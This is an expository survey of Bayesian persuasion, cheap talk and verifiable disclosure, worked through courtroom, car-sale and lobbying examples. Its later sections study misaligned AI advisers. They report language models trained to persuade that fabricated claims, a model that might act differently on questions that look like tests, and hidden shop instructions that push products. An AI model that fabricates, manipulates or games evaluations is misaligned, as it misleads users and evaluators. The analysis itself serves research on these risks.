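*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) offers another way to check that a scheme is optimal, which is to put a price on each state. Suppose a buyer offers the prosecutor the equivalent of two convictions for each guilty defendant's case and nothing for each innocent one's. A group in which a fraction μ is guilty would sell for 2μ per defendant. If the prosecutor kept the group, he would get no convictions when μ is below 0.5 and at most one per defendant otherwise, so he would never lose by selling.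 No scheme can therefore earn him more than the price of all his cases, which is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 convictions per defendant.

With more than three states the graph has too many dimensions to draw. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate, one can plot it against that average, but Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the concave closure then gives only an upper limit. Suppose a consumer's match with a product is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she buys if she expects a match of at least 0.8. If a free trial revealed her match exactly, she would buy with probability 0.2. The firm does better with a trial that reveals only whether the match is above 0.6. The average above that point is exactly 0.8, so she buys with probability 0.4. The concave closure gives a limit of 0.625, but reaching it would require every consumer who did not buy to be certain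 that her match was 0, and almost no matches are that bad.

### When persuasion pays

A sender gains from persuasion if the concave closure lies above his payoff graph at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that needs no graph. The sender can gain only if there is something he would want the receiver to know if he learned it himself. If there is, and if small changes in her beliefs would not change what she does, then he gains. He can design a scheme that sometimes gives her this news and otherwise makes her slightly more pessimistic, but not enough to change what she does. If the judge's prior were 0.6, she would convict without any evidence, and the prosecutor would have nothing he wanted to tell her.

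The estate agent passes this test when waiting costs the owner $4,000, the case in which his cheap talk was useless. He would like to say "take it" whenever waiting would raise the price by less than $10,000, but the average increase in those cases is $5,000, so she waits anyway. If he could bind himself to say "take it" only when the increase is below $8,000, the average would fall to $4,000, and the owner, now indifferent, would accept the offer.

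Under this rule, the agent earns an average of $36 more than if the owner always waited. She gains an average of $6,000 by following his advice, the same as if she always waited. When the increase is $9,000, he would prefer to say "take it", but the rule requires him to say "wait", and without that restraint she would not listen to him.

How much the sender should reveal depends on the curvature of his payoff graph. If the graph is convex (bends upwards), any line between two of its points lies above it, so the sender wants posteriors as far apart as possible and full disclosure is best. If the graph is concave, the lines lie below it and he should disclose nothing. The prosecutor's graph is neither, and his best scheme discloses part of what he could reveal.

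Full disclosure can be optimal even if the graph is not convex. With two states, it is optimal whenever the straight line between the two ends of the graph never falls below the graph. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) includes a short proof. If the graph rises above the line at some belief z, the sender can beat full disclosure with a scheme that leads either to z or to certainty of the state on the other side of the prior from z. If the prior is z itself, he does better by saying nothing. With two states, full disclosure is therefore optimal either at every uncertain prior or at none. It is never the prosecutor's best choice, because he gets a conviction for sure at a belief of 0.5 but would get one only half the time if the judge then learned the truth.

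Dworczak and Kolotilin give the condition for any number of states. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if, at every belief the receiver could hold, letting the receiver learn the exact state would not lower the sender's expected payoff.

### Why the department head tells everything

The department head meets this condition. With squared losses, as we saw, his expected loss is the director's plus b². This is because she grants the average need after any message, so her errors, a − θ, average to zero:

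E(a − θ − b)² = E(a − θ)² − 2b × E(a − θ) + b² = remaining variance + b²

Here E is the average over all states, and the remaining variance is the director's expected loss. Since b² is the same under every scheme, the head can reduce his loss only by reducing hers, so he reveals everything. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, prove that this holds for any bias and any distribution of a one-dimensional state. Even a head who wanted $10 million more than his project needed would choose the honest surveyor, because no scheme can raise the average grant, but an accurate one makes the grant fit the project.

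The result depends on the form of his preferences, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show with a lobbyist who can commission a public study. A politician wants her policy to equal the state ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is

αω + (1 − α)ω*

where ω* is a fixed policy more extreme than any the politician would choose, and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is above 1/2, he commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, he commissions none. At exactly 1/2 he doesn't care.

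The lobbyist's choice depends on how much he wants policy to respond to the state. The politician's policy moves one for one with the state if she is fully informed, and doesn't move at all if she knows nothing. A lobbyist with α = 0.25 wants it to move by a quarter as much as the state, which is closer to no movement than to full movement, so he prefers to leave her ignorant. The extreme policy ω* doesn't affect his choice, however far it is from what she wants, because, like the head's bias, it adds a loss that no study can change.

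Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast this all-or-nothing result with industry-funded studies, which often seem to favour the industry. Slanted studies could still benefit lobbyists if policymakers are not fully rational, if lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or if lobbyists' payoffs have a different form from the one in the model.

The two running examples come out as follows, taking the most informative equilibrium for cheap talk:

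| | No advice | Cheap talk | Commitment | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: director's expected loss | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| A: department head's expected loss | 0.093 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B: judge's accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B: conviction rate | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Commitment makes the department head completely honest, but the prosecutor uses it to give advice that is useless to the judge. A receiver who knows only that an adviser is bound to a rule therefore knows little about how useful his advice will be. She also needs to know what he wanted when he chose the rule.

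A single receiver who understands the scheme can't lose by it, since she could always ignore the message, but a group can. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, describe three voters who decide by majority on a proposal. In each of three equally likely states, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each. Every voter's expected payoff is −0.3, so without information they all reject it. If they knew the state, the two losers would outvote the winner.

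A politician who wants the proposal to pass can commission a pilot study that identifies one voter who is certain to lose and reveals nothing else. Each of the other two then has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 0.05, so both vote in favour. The proposal passes every time, and all three voters are worse off on average than they would have been without the study.

### A misaligned AI as the sender

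The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's report, but she had only one question to decide. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a human can gain from a misaligned AI system when there are many questions. The state is a string of n bits. The human guesses every bit and gets one point for each correct guess. The AI system knows the string and gets one point each time the human guesses 1, correct or not. For example, a shopping assistant might be rewarded for every product a customer buys, while the customer wants to buy only the good ones. With a single bit and a prior of 0.3, the model is the same as example B.

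Let R₀ be the number of bits that the human can expect to get right without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any scheme that is optimal for the sender, the expected number of correct guesses is at most

(n + R₀)/2

Without advice the human can expect to make n − R₀ mistakes, so the advice removes at most half of them. Guessing the likelier value of each bit is right at least half the time, so R₀ is at least n/2. The advice can therefore multiply the human's score by at most 3/2, while full information could double it. This is an upper limit on the human's gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The only lower limit on the score is R₀, which the human can always get by ignoring the advice.

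The proof begins with a conflict over each bit. Add the human's point for a correct guess to the sender's point for a guess of 1. The sum is at most 2 if the bit is really 1, and exactly 1 if it is really 0. Write R and S for the two sides' expected scores, and P for the expected number of 1s in the string. Then

R + S ≤ n + P

The more the sender is guaranteed to get, the less is left for the human. To show that the sender can get a lot, Yachbes and Tardos describe a simple scheme. The sender draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the human both the true string and the decoy, without saying which is which. The human considers the two equally likely to be the true one, so at any position where at least one of them has a 1, guessing 1 is at least as good as guessing 0. When both guesses are equally good, the human is assumed to choose the one the sender prefers, as in the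 courtroom example.

If a bit has probability p of being 1, the human now guesses 1 with probability 2p − p². For comparison, a prosecutor working on that bit alone could get a guess of 1 with probability 2p, or with certainty if p is at least 1/2. Call the sum of these maximum probabilities M. A little algebra shows that the decoy scheme gives the sender at least (M + P)/2, so his best scheme must give him at least that much too. Substituting this into the inequality gives

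R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2

For each bit, the maximum probability exceeds p by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the human's chance of getting that bit wrong without advice. M − P therefore equals n − R₀, and the bound follows.

If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing, because the sender can run the prosecutor's scheme on each bit separately and collect the full M points, which leaves the human with R₀. The gain is still small if the bits are almost independent. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits that have the same individual probabilities, the human gains at most ηn.

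Stronger correlation can help the human, because a message about one bit also reveals something about the others. The sender may then be unable to collect all M points, and the human's gain can be as large as the shortfall. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six bits in which M is 5.8 but no scheme gives the sender more than 5. The human expects 3.1 correct guesses without advice and 3.9 under one of the sender's optimal schemes, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

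The figure of 3.9 in the 39/31 example assumes that, among schemes the sender likes equally well, he picks the one that is best for the human. Five of the six bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the prior, so if the sender says nothing, a human who settles ties in the sender's favour guesses 1 on all five. Silence therefore also gives the sender the maximum of 5, but it leaves the human with only 3.1. A misaligned system has no obvious reason to pick the scheme that is better for the human.

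Other assumptions limit how well the bounds apply to real AI systems. The sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, whereas a system with preferences like the department head's would reveal everything. Every bit counts equally and separately, so the model leaves out decisions in which one fact matters only in combination with another. The sender also sees the whole string and has no rivals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies competition among several misaligned systems.

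Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's signaling scheme. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and lets the receiver learn the scheme over repeated rounds.

The Bayesian persuasion model also rules out fabrication, because the human sees exactly the message that the scheme produces. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for shifting the belief of a juror played by another model. After training, the prosecutors made more than four times as many fabricated claims per trial. The Bayesian persuasion model also assumes that the sender commits to his scheme before he knows the state. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) instead uses cheap talk as its benchmark, on the grounds that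 language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify.

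## Weak commitment, and whether a deployed AI model is committed

The prosecutor in example B wins 60 convictions out of 100 because he keeps to his rule even when the investigation reports "innocent" and he would like to break it. The law holds him to the rule by requiring him to report all the results. Other advisers are bound less firmly. A school can publish its grading policy, an auditor can compare a firm's reports with its records, and an adviser who expects to be asked again may keep his word so that people believe him next time.

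*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits commitment into three parts, any of which can fail. The sender chooses a rule before the game starts, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then follows it.

Some failures of commitment do the sender little harm. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who cannot forge evidence but gathers it in private and shows only what he likes, as a drug company might with its clinical trials. He can still do as well as under full commitment if he can always run at least one experiment and the receiver can punish him, for example by refusing approval. The punishment must be no better for him, in any state, than the actions she would take under full commitment.

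Suppose the prosecutor can secretly run the same test twice and show the judge one result. If the test wrongly reported "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants, two tries would produce at least one "guilty" result for about 67 percent of them. The judge knows the prosecutor can test twice, so she would acquit. The prosecutor therefore picks a stricter test that is wrong about only 24 percent of the innocent. Two tries give him a "guilty" result for 3/7 of them, and he still gets 60 convictions.

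*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds a limit to this under a stricter notion of equilibrium. Suppose the sender's best scheme sometimes leaves the receiver with a belief at which he would gain by showing her more evidence. If she is unsure how much evidence he has, he may be unable to get his full commitment payoff. The prosecutor doesn't face this problem, because "guilty" already gets him a conviction and "innocent" proves innocence.

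### When someone may have tampered with the report

In the courtroom example, the judge knows that the evidence is real. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) drops this assumption. The sender announces an official scheme, and the message comes from that scheme with probability χ, which the paper calls the sender's *credibility*. Otherwise the sender learns the state and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver sees the message but not where it came from. With χ = 1 this is Bayesian persuasion, and with χ = 0 it is cheap talk.

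The following calculation applies their model to example B. Whenever the prosecutor can choose the message, he says "guilty". Suppose the official investigation is perfectly accurate. The judge then hears "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction 1 − χ of the innocent ones. As before, she convicts only if that fraction is at most 3/7, so χ must be at least 4/7. If χ is lower, she acquits everyone, because "guilty" is too weak as evidence to convict on even with a perfect investigation, and a less accurate one would make it weaker.

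Above 4/7, the prosecutor can afford some official errors too. If the official investigation reports "guilty" for an innocent defendant with probability x, he wants official errors and tampering together to reach the old limit:

χx + (1 − χ) = 3/7

The value of x is 2/7 when χ = 0.8 and 0 when χ = 4/7. The conviction rate stays at 0.6 as credibility falls to 4/7, and below that it drops to zero. The stricter judge, who convicts only at a posterior of at least 0.9, will convict on a guilty report only if at most 1/21 of innocent defendants are falsely reported as guilty. Her conviction rate therefore drops to zero once credibility falls below 20/21, or about 95 percent.

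Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a "collapse of trust". They prove that it happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender benefits from commitment. But it rarely happens at full credibility, so the results for a fully committed sender usually still hold when there is a very small chance of tampering.

The judge gains nothing from any of this. As credibility falls towards 4/7 the official investigation becomes more accurate, but the tampering cancels the improvement and she is right 70 percent of the time throughout. Other receivers can gain from dealing with a less credible sender, as Lipnowski and colleagues show with a country's leader who wants a firm to invest. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm's profits are as follows:

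| | Large investment (2) | Small investment (1) | None (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good economy | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Bad economy | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |

The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and the small one if it thinks the probability is at least 1/4 but less than 3/4. The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If nobody can tamper with it, the best report for her raises the firm's probability to 3/4 or lowers it to 1/4, with equal chance. The firm invests 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as it would earn by making the small investment without a report.

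If credibility falls to 2/3, the same report no longer works, because the leader would send the good message whenever she could tamper with the report, and the firm would discount it. She does best by commissioning a report that reveals the state of the economy exactly unless she tampers with it. Allowing for tampering, the firm then puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 after a good report and invests 2. It invests nothing after a bad report. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, while the average investment the leader obtains falls from 3/2 to 4/3.

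The firm gains because the leader used to soften her bad news, leaving the firm with a belief of 1/4, which was just high enough for a small investment. To keep her good news believable, she now sometimes has to admit outright that the economy is bad, which saves the firm from investing in it. The prosecutor's "innocent" is already conclusive, so he has no softened news to give up. Mistrust stops helping the firm when credibility falls below 2/3, because the leader can then do no better than say nothing, and the firm's profit goes back to 1/4.

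When interests partly coincide, a little commitment can help both sides. Lipnowski and colleagues cite Min's 2021 result that, in Crawford and Sobel's uniform example (the setting of example A), both players do strictly better if the sender has some chance of being committed than if he has none.

### When the receiver sees only the totals

Nobody outside a university can check how it marked each student, but many universities publish the share of students who got each grade. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask when publishing such shares is enough to hold a sender to his scheme for choosing messages. They call a scheme *credible* if, given how the receiver responds to each message, the sender cannot gain by switching to another scheme that sends each message as often as the original does.

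The prosecutor has promised 60 reports of "guilty" and 40 of "innocent". If he says "guilty" 70 times, the judge will notice. He could clear ten guilty defendants and accuse ten more innocent ones without her noticing, but he would gain nothing because he would still have 60 convictions. Lin and Liu show that no sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state gains from such a swap, so for these senders a promise about totals is as good as full commitment.

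This honesty is fragile, because the prosecutor doesn't lose by the swap either. A small bribe from a guilty defendant would be enough to make him do it.

Lin and Liu's used-car dealer fails the test with the same numbers. Of his 100 cars, 30 are good, and a buyer will buy a car only if it has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. The dealer gets 2 for each car he sells, 1 for each good car he keeps and nothing for each bad car he keeps. If he could commit, he would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, selling 60 cars for a payoff of 120. But he could get 150 by failing the 30 good cars and passing 60 bad ones, because he would still sell 60 cars and would also keep the good ones. The buyer would see the same totals, but every car he bought would be bad.

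No other informative scheme works. If buyers buy cars with a certain grade, at least half of those cars must be good, and some other grade must have a smaller share of good cars. The dealer then gains by swapping good cars in the first grade for bad cars in the second, so a buyer who understands this never buys.

A school that wants employers to hire its students can pass the test with the same numbers. Suppose it gets 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping their grades would leave the school worse off, because the weak student would get the able student's job. The school and the employer both gain more from a job for the able student, whereas the dealer would rather sell the bad car and the buyer would rather have the good one.

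With more than two states or actions, the sender might profit from moving several cases round in a circle, even if no single swap pays. Lin and Liu therefore test every cycle. Take any list of state and action pairs that occur under the scheme, and give each state the action of the next pair in the list, with the last state taking the first action. The sender's total payoff u must not rise:

u(θ₁, a₁) + … + u(θₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(θ₁, a₂) + … + u(θₙ, a₁)

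The department head from example A passes this test even when he reveals everything. Suppose he submits many projects, and the finance director checks only that his figures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the true needs are. He can't add 0.1 to every figure, because the figures would no longer match that spread. He could swap the figures for two projects that need 0.2 and 0.6, but that would raise his total loss from 0.02 to 0.34. The director can therefore get the truth without checking any individual project, provided there are enough projects and she knows how the true needs are spread.

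### What an adviser with obvious motives can say

A sender who isn't bound even by the totals is back to cheap talk. The prosecutor can then achieve nothing, but some other senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is can still persuade. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank advising a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability. The think tank gets 2 if she passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she does nothing, whichever reform is good. She passes a reform only if she is at least 3/4 sure it is good, and at exactly 3/4 she is indifferent.

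If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. The solution is to make that recommendation less convincing, so the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. When the lawmaker hears reform 2 recommended, her probability that it is good is exactly 3/4, and she passes it half the time. The think tank recommends reform 1 only when it is good, so she always follows that recommendation. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to depart from its rule.

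If the think tank could commit, it could use the same rule as in cheap talk, and the lawmaker could pass reform 2 every time it was recommended. The think tank's expected payoff would be 5/3. Its messages would be no more informative, and the lawmaker would be no better off, because at a belief of 3/4 she is indifferent between passing reform 2 and refusing it. Commitment only removes her refusals. In cheap talk she has to refuse reform 2 some of the time, because otherwise the think tank would have no reason to recommend reform 1.

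A committed sender can join any two points on his payoff graph with a straight line. A cheap-talk sender with these preferences can use only flat lines, because all his messages must be worth the same to him. The highest payoff he can reach with flat lines is the *quasiconcave envelope* of the graph. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the value of commitment is the gap between this envelope and the concave closure. For the think tank, the gap is 5/3 − 1, or 2/3. The prosecutor's graph only steps upwards, so flat lines gain him nothing at a prior of 0.3, and the gap is the full 0.6 he gets with commitment.

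The think tank can advise credibly because it has two different things to recommend. For the same reason, a seller who earns the same on each of many products can credibly tell a buyer which is best. But the think tank's equilibrium requires the lawmaker to be indifferent and refuse exactly half the time, and a little private information of her own could break the equilibrium. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) shows when such equilibria survive if the receiver has a tiny amount of private information.

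### Are fixed weights a commitment?

Theorists disagree about which of these models fits an AI adviser. A language model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* treats fixing the weights and deploying the model as commitment to a rule, and its results on rival advisers depend on this assumption. *Truthful AI Advisors* instead argues for cheap talk, on the grounds that a model answers after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a verified policy.

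An adviser can be committed even if it speaks after seeing the facts. A school that keeps to a published grading policy, for example, assigns grades after seeing students' work. Weights that the developer fixed before the user asked her question can bind a model's answer in the same way.

However, a rule can be fixed and still be useless. Suppose training has produced a shopping assistant that picks the sentence most likely to sell each product. Its weights never change, but it praises everything, and a customer who knew this would ignore it, as the judge ignores the prosecutor's unsupported claims. Its owner would sell more with an assistant that sometimes admitted a product was bad. Fixed weights let the owner commit to such a rule, but a customer can't infer from them that the owner has chosen one.

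The objection about verification is much harder to answer, because commitment can change what the receiver believes only if she knows the rule. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests that a user knows it indirectly, from which product she is using and how it has answered her and others in the past. But past answers help her learn the rule only if somebody later finds out what was true. A customer who has seen the assistant recommend 60 products out of 100 can't tell whether those 60 included the good ones, just as the car buyer couldn't.

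A tester who knows which products are bad can put thousands of cases to the same weights and count how often the assistant recommends a bad one, which nobody could do with an estate agent. This is the best argument for treating a deployed model as committed. It holds only if the system she tests is the one customers later use, and if the assistant doesn't respond differently to questions that look like tests.

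Hidden instructions can break that link. A shop that uses somebody else's model can add instructions that customers never see, such as an order to push whatever is overstocked. The weights determine how the assistant responds to the instructions and the question together, but the shop chooses the instructions, so the developer may be committed while the shop is not. If the shop can rewrite the instructions after learning which goods are defective, its advice is cheap talk, even if the developer fixed the weights long before. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* counts a provider's safety layer and refusal policy as part of the rule, and by the same logic the hidden instructions belong in it.

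Updates cause a similar problem, since old answers and old tests describe the old version. The model of weak institutions can be used to calculate how much this matters. Suppose 30 percent of products are worth buying, a customer buys if she thinks the chance that a product is worth buying is at least 50 percent, and tests showed that the assistant recommended only good products. If she now thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an update or a new instruction makes it recommend everything, its recommendation still raises her estimate to 0.3/0.44, or about 68 percent, and she buys. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such a change, her estimate reaches only about 46 percent and she should ignore the advice.

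She can tolerate less doubt about whether the assistant has changed if the tested version was biased. If that version recommended 3/7 of the bad products, as the prosecutor would have designed it to, the slightest suspicion of a change makes the assistant's advice worthless. She has to guess how likely a change is, because tests of the old version don't measure that.

Whether a deployed model is committed depends on who controls the system and what the user can check. A hospital that keeps one version of a model, writes the instructions itself and tests the model on patients with known diagnoses is dealing with something close to a committed sender. Cheap talk is the better starting point for a shopper whose assistant's version and instructions can change overnight without her knowing.

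### A model that announces how often it lies

If the receiver doesn't know the rule, perhaps the sender can tell her. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models do this in conversation. In their example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance that he is lying. The buyer can then work out how much to trust his praise.

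In example B, 30 percent of cars are good. If the seller praises all of those and 80 percent of the bad ones, his praise raises the buyer's probability that a car is good to only about 0.35. If he says that he lies about 3/7 of the bad cars, that probability reaches 0.5 and she buys. In Bayesian persuasion, the persuader chooses the percentages that persuade best while still leaving the listener willing to accept.

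He and colleagues tested this on everyday persuasion scenarios, with other language models as the listeners, and counted how often the listener accepted. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and was given the probabilities and payoffs, it succeeded 98 percent of the time on average by setting out the calculation, compared with 58 percent for a simple appeal and 56 percent for a more elaborate rhetorical one. When it had to work out the probabilities and payoffs itself, the calculation had almost no advantage over the simple appeal, at 87 percent against 84, though a version of the calculation in ordinary prose reached 96 percent.

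They also checked whether the listeners followed the reasoning. Listeners who had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted in 80 percent of cases when the calculations were correct, 56 percent when they were incorrect, and 75 percent when they looked the same but had no bearing on the decision. The listeners evidently noticed many of the errors, but most of the effect could have come from how the mathematics looked. Some of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages also felt that the calculations carried "a sense of authority", even when they hadn't fully checked them.

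Nothing in this set-up makes the announced percentage credible. A seller with a bad car can say that he lies about 3/7 of bad cars, or about one in ten, which would raise the buyer's probability to 0.81. He faces no penalty for either statement, so he will make whichever one sells the car. The announcement is cheap talk, and a buyer who reasons as the judge does would ignore it. In terms of the three parts that Lin and colleagues distinguish, the seller has told the buyer a rule, but he may have chosen it after he saw the car, and he need not follow it.

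The high success rates therefore show that these listeners believed the announcement, but not that they had a reason to. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how trust might decay over longer relationships, where listeners could grow sceptical of such promises. To give the buyer a reason, someone would have to compare the seller's claims with the cars. Out of 100 cars, a seller who lies about 3/7 of the bad ones will praise 60, and one who lies about all of them will praise 100. Counting the praised cars is enough to catch the second seller, but somebody has to inspect the cars to catch a seller who praises 60 and picks the wrong ones.

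## Evidence the receiver can check

If a seller says that he lies about 3/7 of his bad cars, the buyer has no reason to believe the figure. He would do better with an inspection report from a garage that she trusts. He can show her the report or withhold it, but he can't alter it.

Grossman and Milgrom studied this case, called verifiable disclosure. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal each one. He can be as vague as he likes, but his statements must be true. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might keep a salesman truthful.

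### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose a used car is worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 or $10,000, with equal probability. The seller has an inspection report that shows its value, and the buyer knows he has it. She pays whatever she expects the car to be worth.

If no seller showed his report, she would pay the average, $6,000. Sellers with cars worth $8,000 or $10,000 would then gain by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining cars are worth $4,000 on average, so she pays $4,000 for each. The seller of a $6,000 car now shows his report too, which lowers the price of the rest to $3,000, so the seller of a $4,000 car also shows his. Only the worst car is left, and she can infer its value without seeing a report. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

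The buyer can skip the intermediate rounds by assuming from the start that a seller who shows nothing has the worst car. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best reply is to disclose everything. A skeptical buyer also assumes the worst about vague statements. If a seller proves only that his car is worth at least $6,000, she should pay $6,000, because a seller with a better car would have proved more.

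The department head in example A behaves in much the same way if he has suppliers' quotations that prove what his project needs. Suppose the finance director at first grants 0.5 to anyone who shows no quotations. Heads who need between 0.3 and 0.5 will then keep quiet. Those who need more will show their quotations because 0.5 is too little, and those who need less than 0.3 will show theirs because 0.5 is too much even for them. The silent heads therefore need 0.4 on average, so the director lowers the grant to 0.4, and then only heads who need between 0.2 and 0.4 keep quiet. Her estimate keeps falling until she takes silence to mean a need of zero. She then always learns the truth, and the head's expected loss is 0.01, the same as if he could commit.

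In example B, suppose the prosecutor has conclusive evidence about every defendant and may suppress it. He proves the guilt of the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and says nothing about the other 70. The judge convicts the 30 and acquits the rest, so her accuracy is 1. He wins more convictions than in cheap talk, where nobody believed him and he won none, but only half of the 60 he could win by committing to a rule.

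### What the argument needs

Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing which way the seller wants to mislead her. Suppose an antique is equally likely to be worth $0, $50 or $100, and a valuer can prove its value. The buyer thinks the valuer is equally likely to gain from a high price or a low one. If she estimates the value at $50 when he stays silent, a valuer who wants a high price will prove a value of $100 and hide a value of $0, while one who wants a low price will do the opposite. The values they hide average $50, so her estimate is correct and unravelling does not occur.

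*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that the receiver is not always better off knowing the adviser's motives. In the paper's model, a seller discloses information to steer buyers from less profitable goods to more profitable ones. If a regulator makes him reveal how much he earns on each sale, he loses this reason to disclose and may tell buyers less about the goods.

The sender must also have something to gain by proving good news. At a prior of 0.6, for example, the judge already convicts without evidence, so the prosecutor can stay silent in every case. His silence then carries no information, so she has no reason to stop convicting.

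Disclosure has to be free as well. Let the car be worth anything from $0 to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and suppose the inspection report costs the seller $1,000. If all sellers with cars below some value t stay silent, buyers pay t/2 for an unreported car. The seller at the threshold is indifferent between the two choices, so

t − 1,000 = t/2

and t is $2,000. The worst fifth of cars go unreported. Their sellers get $1,000 each, and none of them could gain by paying for a report.

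### When the seller may have nothing to show

The argument also assumes that the buyer knows the evidence exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would change the share price without affecting earnings. In his model, the manager may have no information and can't prove that he has none, so investors who hear nothing don't know whether he is hiding bad news.

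The same thing can happen with cars. Suppose 75 percent of sellers have a free inspection report, and the other 25 percent have never had the car inspected and don't know its value. A seller with a report shows it only if the car is worth more than the threshold t, which is the price buyers pay when they see no report.

Buyers pay $3,333 for a car when the seller shows no report. Of every 100 sellers, 25 have no report, and their cars are worth $5,000 on average. Another 25 hide reports showing a value below $3,333, and their cars are worth $1,667 on average. The remaining 50 show their reports. The cars sold without a report are therefore worth $3,333 on average, which equals the price, so nobody wants to change what they do.

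If a fraction p of sellers have reports, the same calculation gives

t = 10,000 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

When half of sellers have reports, the threshold is about $4,142. When 99 percent have them, it is still $909, so even a 1 percent chance that a seller has no report lets about 9 percent of the sellers with reports hide bad news.

Buyers don't lose money from this, because they pay the right price on average. Sellers with no report to show do lose, because their cars are worth $5,000 on average but sell for only $3,333. The difference goes to sellers who have bad reports and pretend to have none.

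In the courtroom example, missing evidence harms only the prosecutor's case. If he has proof of guilt or innocence for 80 percent of defendants, he convicts 24 of the 30 guilty ones and the judge acquits everyone else. Six guilty defendants therefore go free, and the judge's accuracy is 0.94. The prosecutor gains nothing by hiding proof of innocence, because at a prior of 0.3 the judge would acquit anyway.

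### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Suppose a quarter of buyers think that an unreported car is worth the overall average of $5,000, and a seller meets one buyer at random. If every seller has a free report, those with cars worth less than $2,000 will hide theirs. Careful buyers offer $1,000 for such a car and careless ones offer $5,000, so the average offer is $2,000. A minority of careless buyers is therefore enough to stop the unravelling, and those buyers overpay by $4,000 on average.

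*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on what she saw. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how he expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. However, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

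The senders who withheld bad news therefore seem to have understood their audience well. The result about feedback also matters outside the laboratory, because a buyer may never learn what the seller withheld.

Two studies of real markets found that buyers behaved differently once disclosure became compulsory. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in the first version of a paper on communication experiments, describe Mathios's study of American salad dressings before and after a law required nutrition labels. Low-fat dressings had carried labels before the law, while a range of high-fat ones had not. After the law, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. If shoppers had already assumed that an unlabelled dressing was among the fattiest, they would have learned nothing new from the labels. Jin and Leslie found that when restaurants had to display hygiene grades, customers responded more to hygiene,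 scores improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. The basic model treats quality as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of improved scores.

### An experiment on commitment and checkability together

In theory, an adviser who has not committed to a reporting rule reveals everything if the receiver can check the evidence, and reveals nothing to a receiver like the judge if the evidence can't be checked. Commitment should make the amounts revealed in the two cases converge. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, using one game that becomes cheap talk, disclosure or Bayesian persuasion depending on two settings.

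An urn holds two blue balls and one red ball, and a computer draws one of them. The receiver guesses the colour and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever colour was drawn. This is example B with a prior of 1/3.

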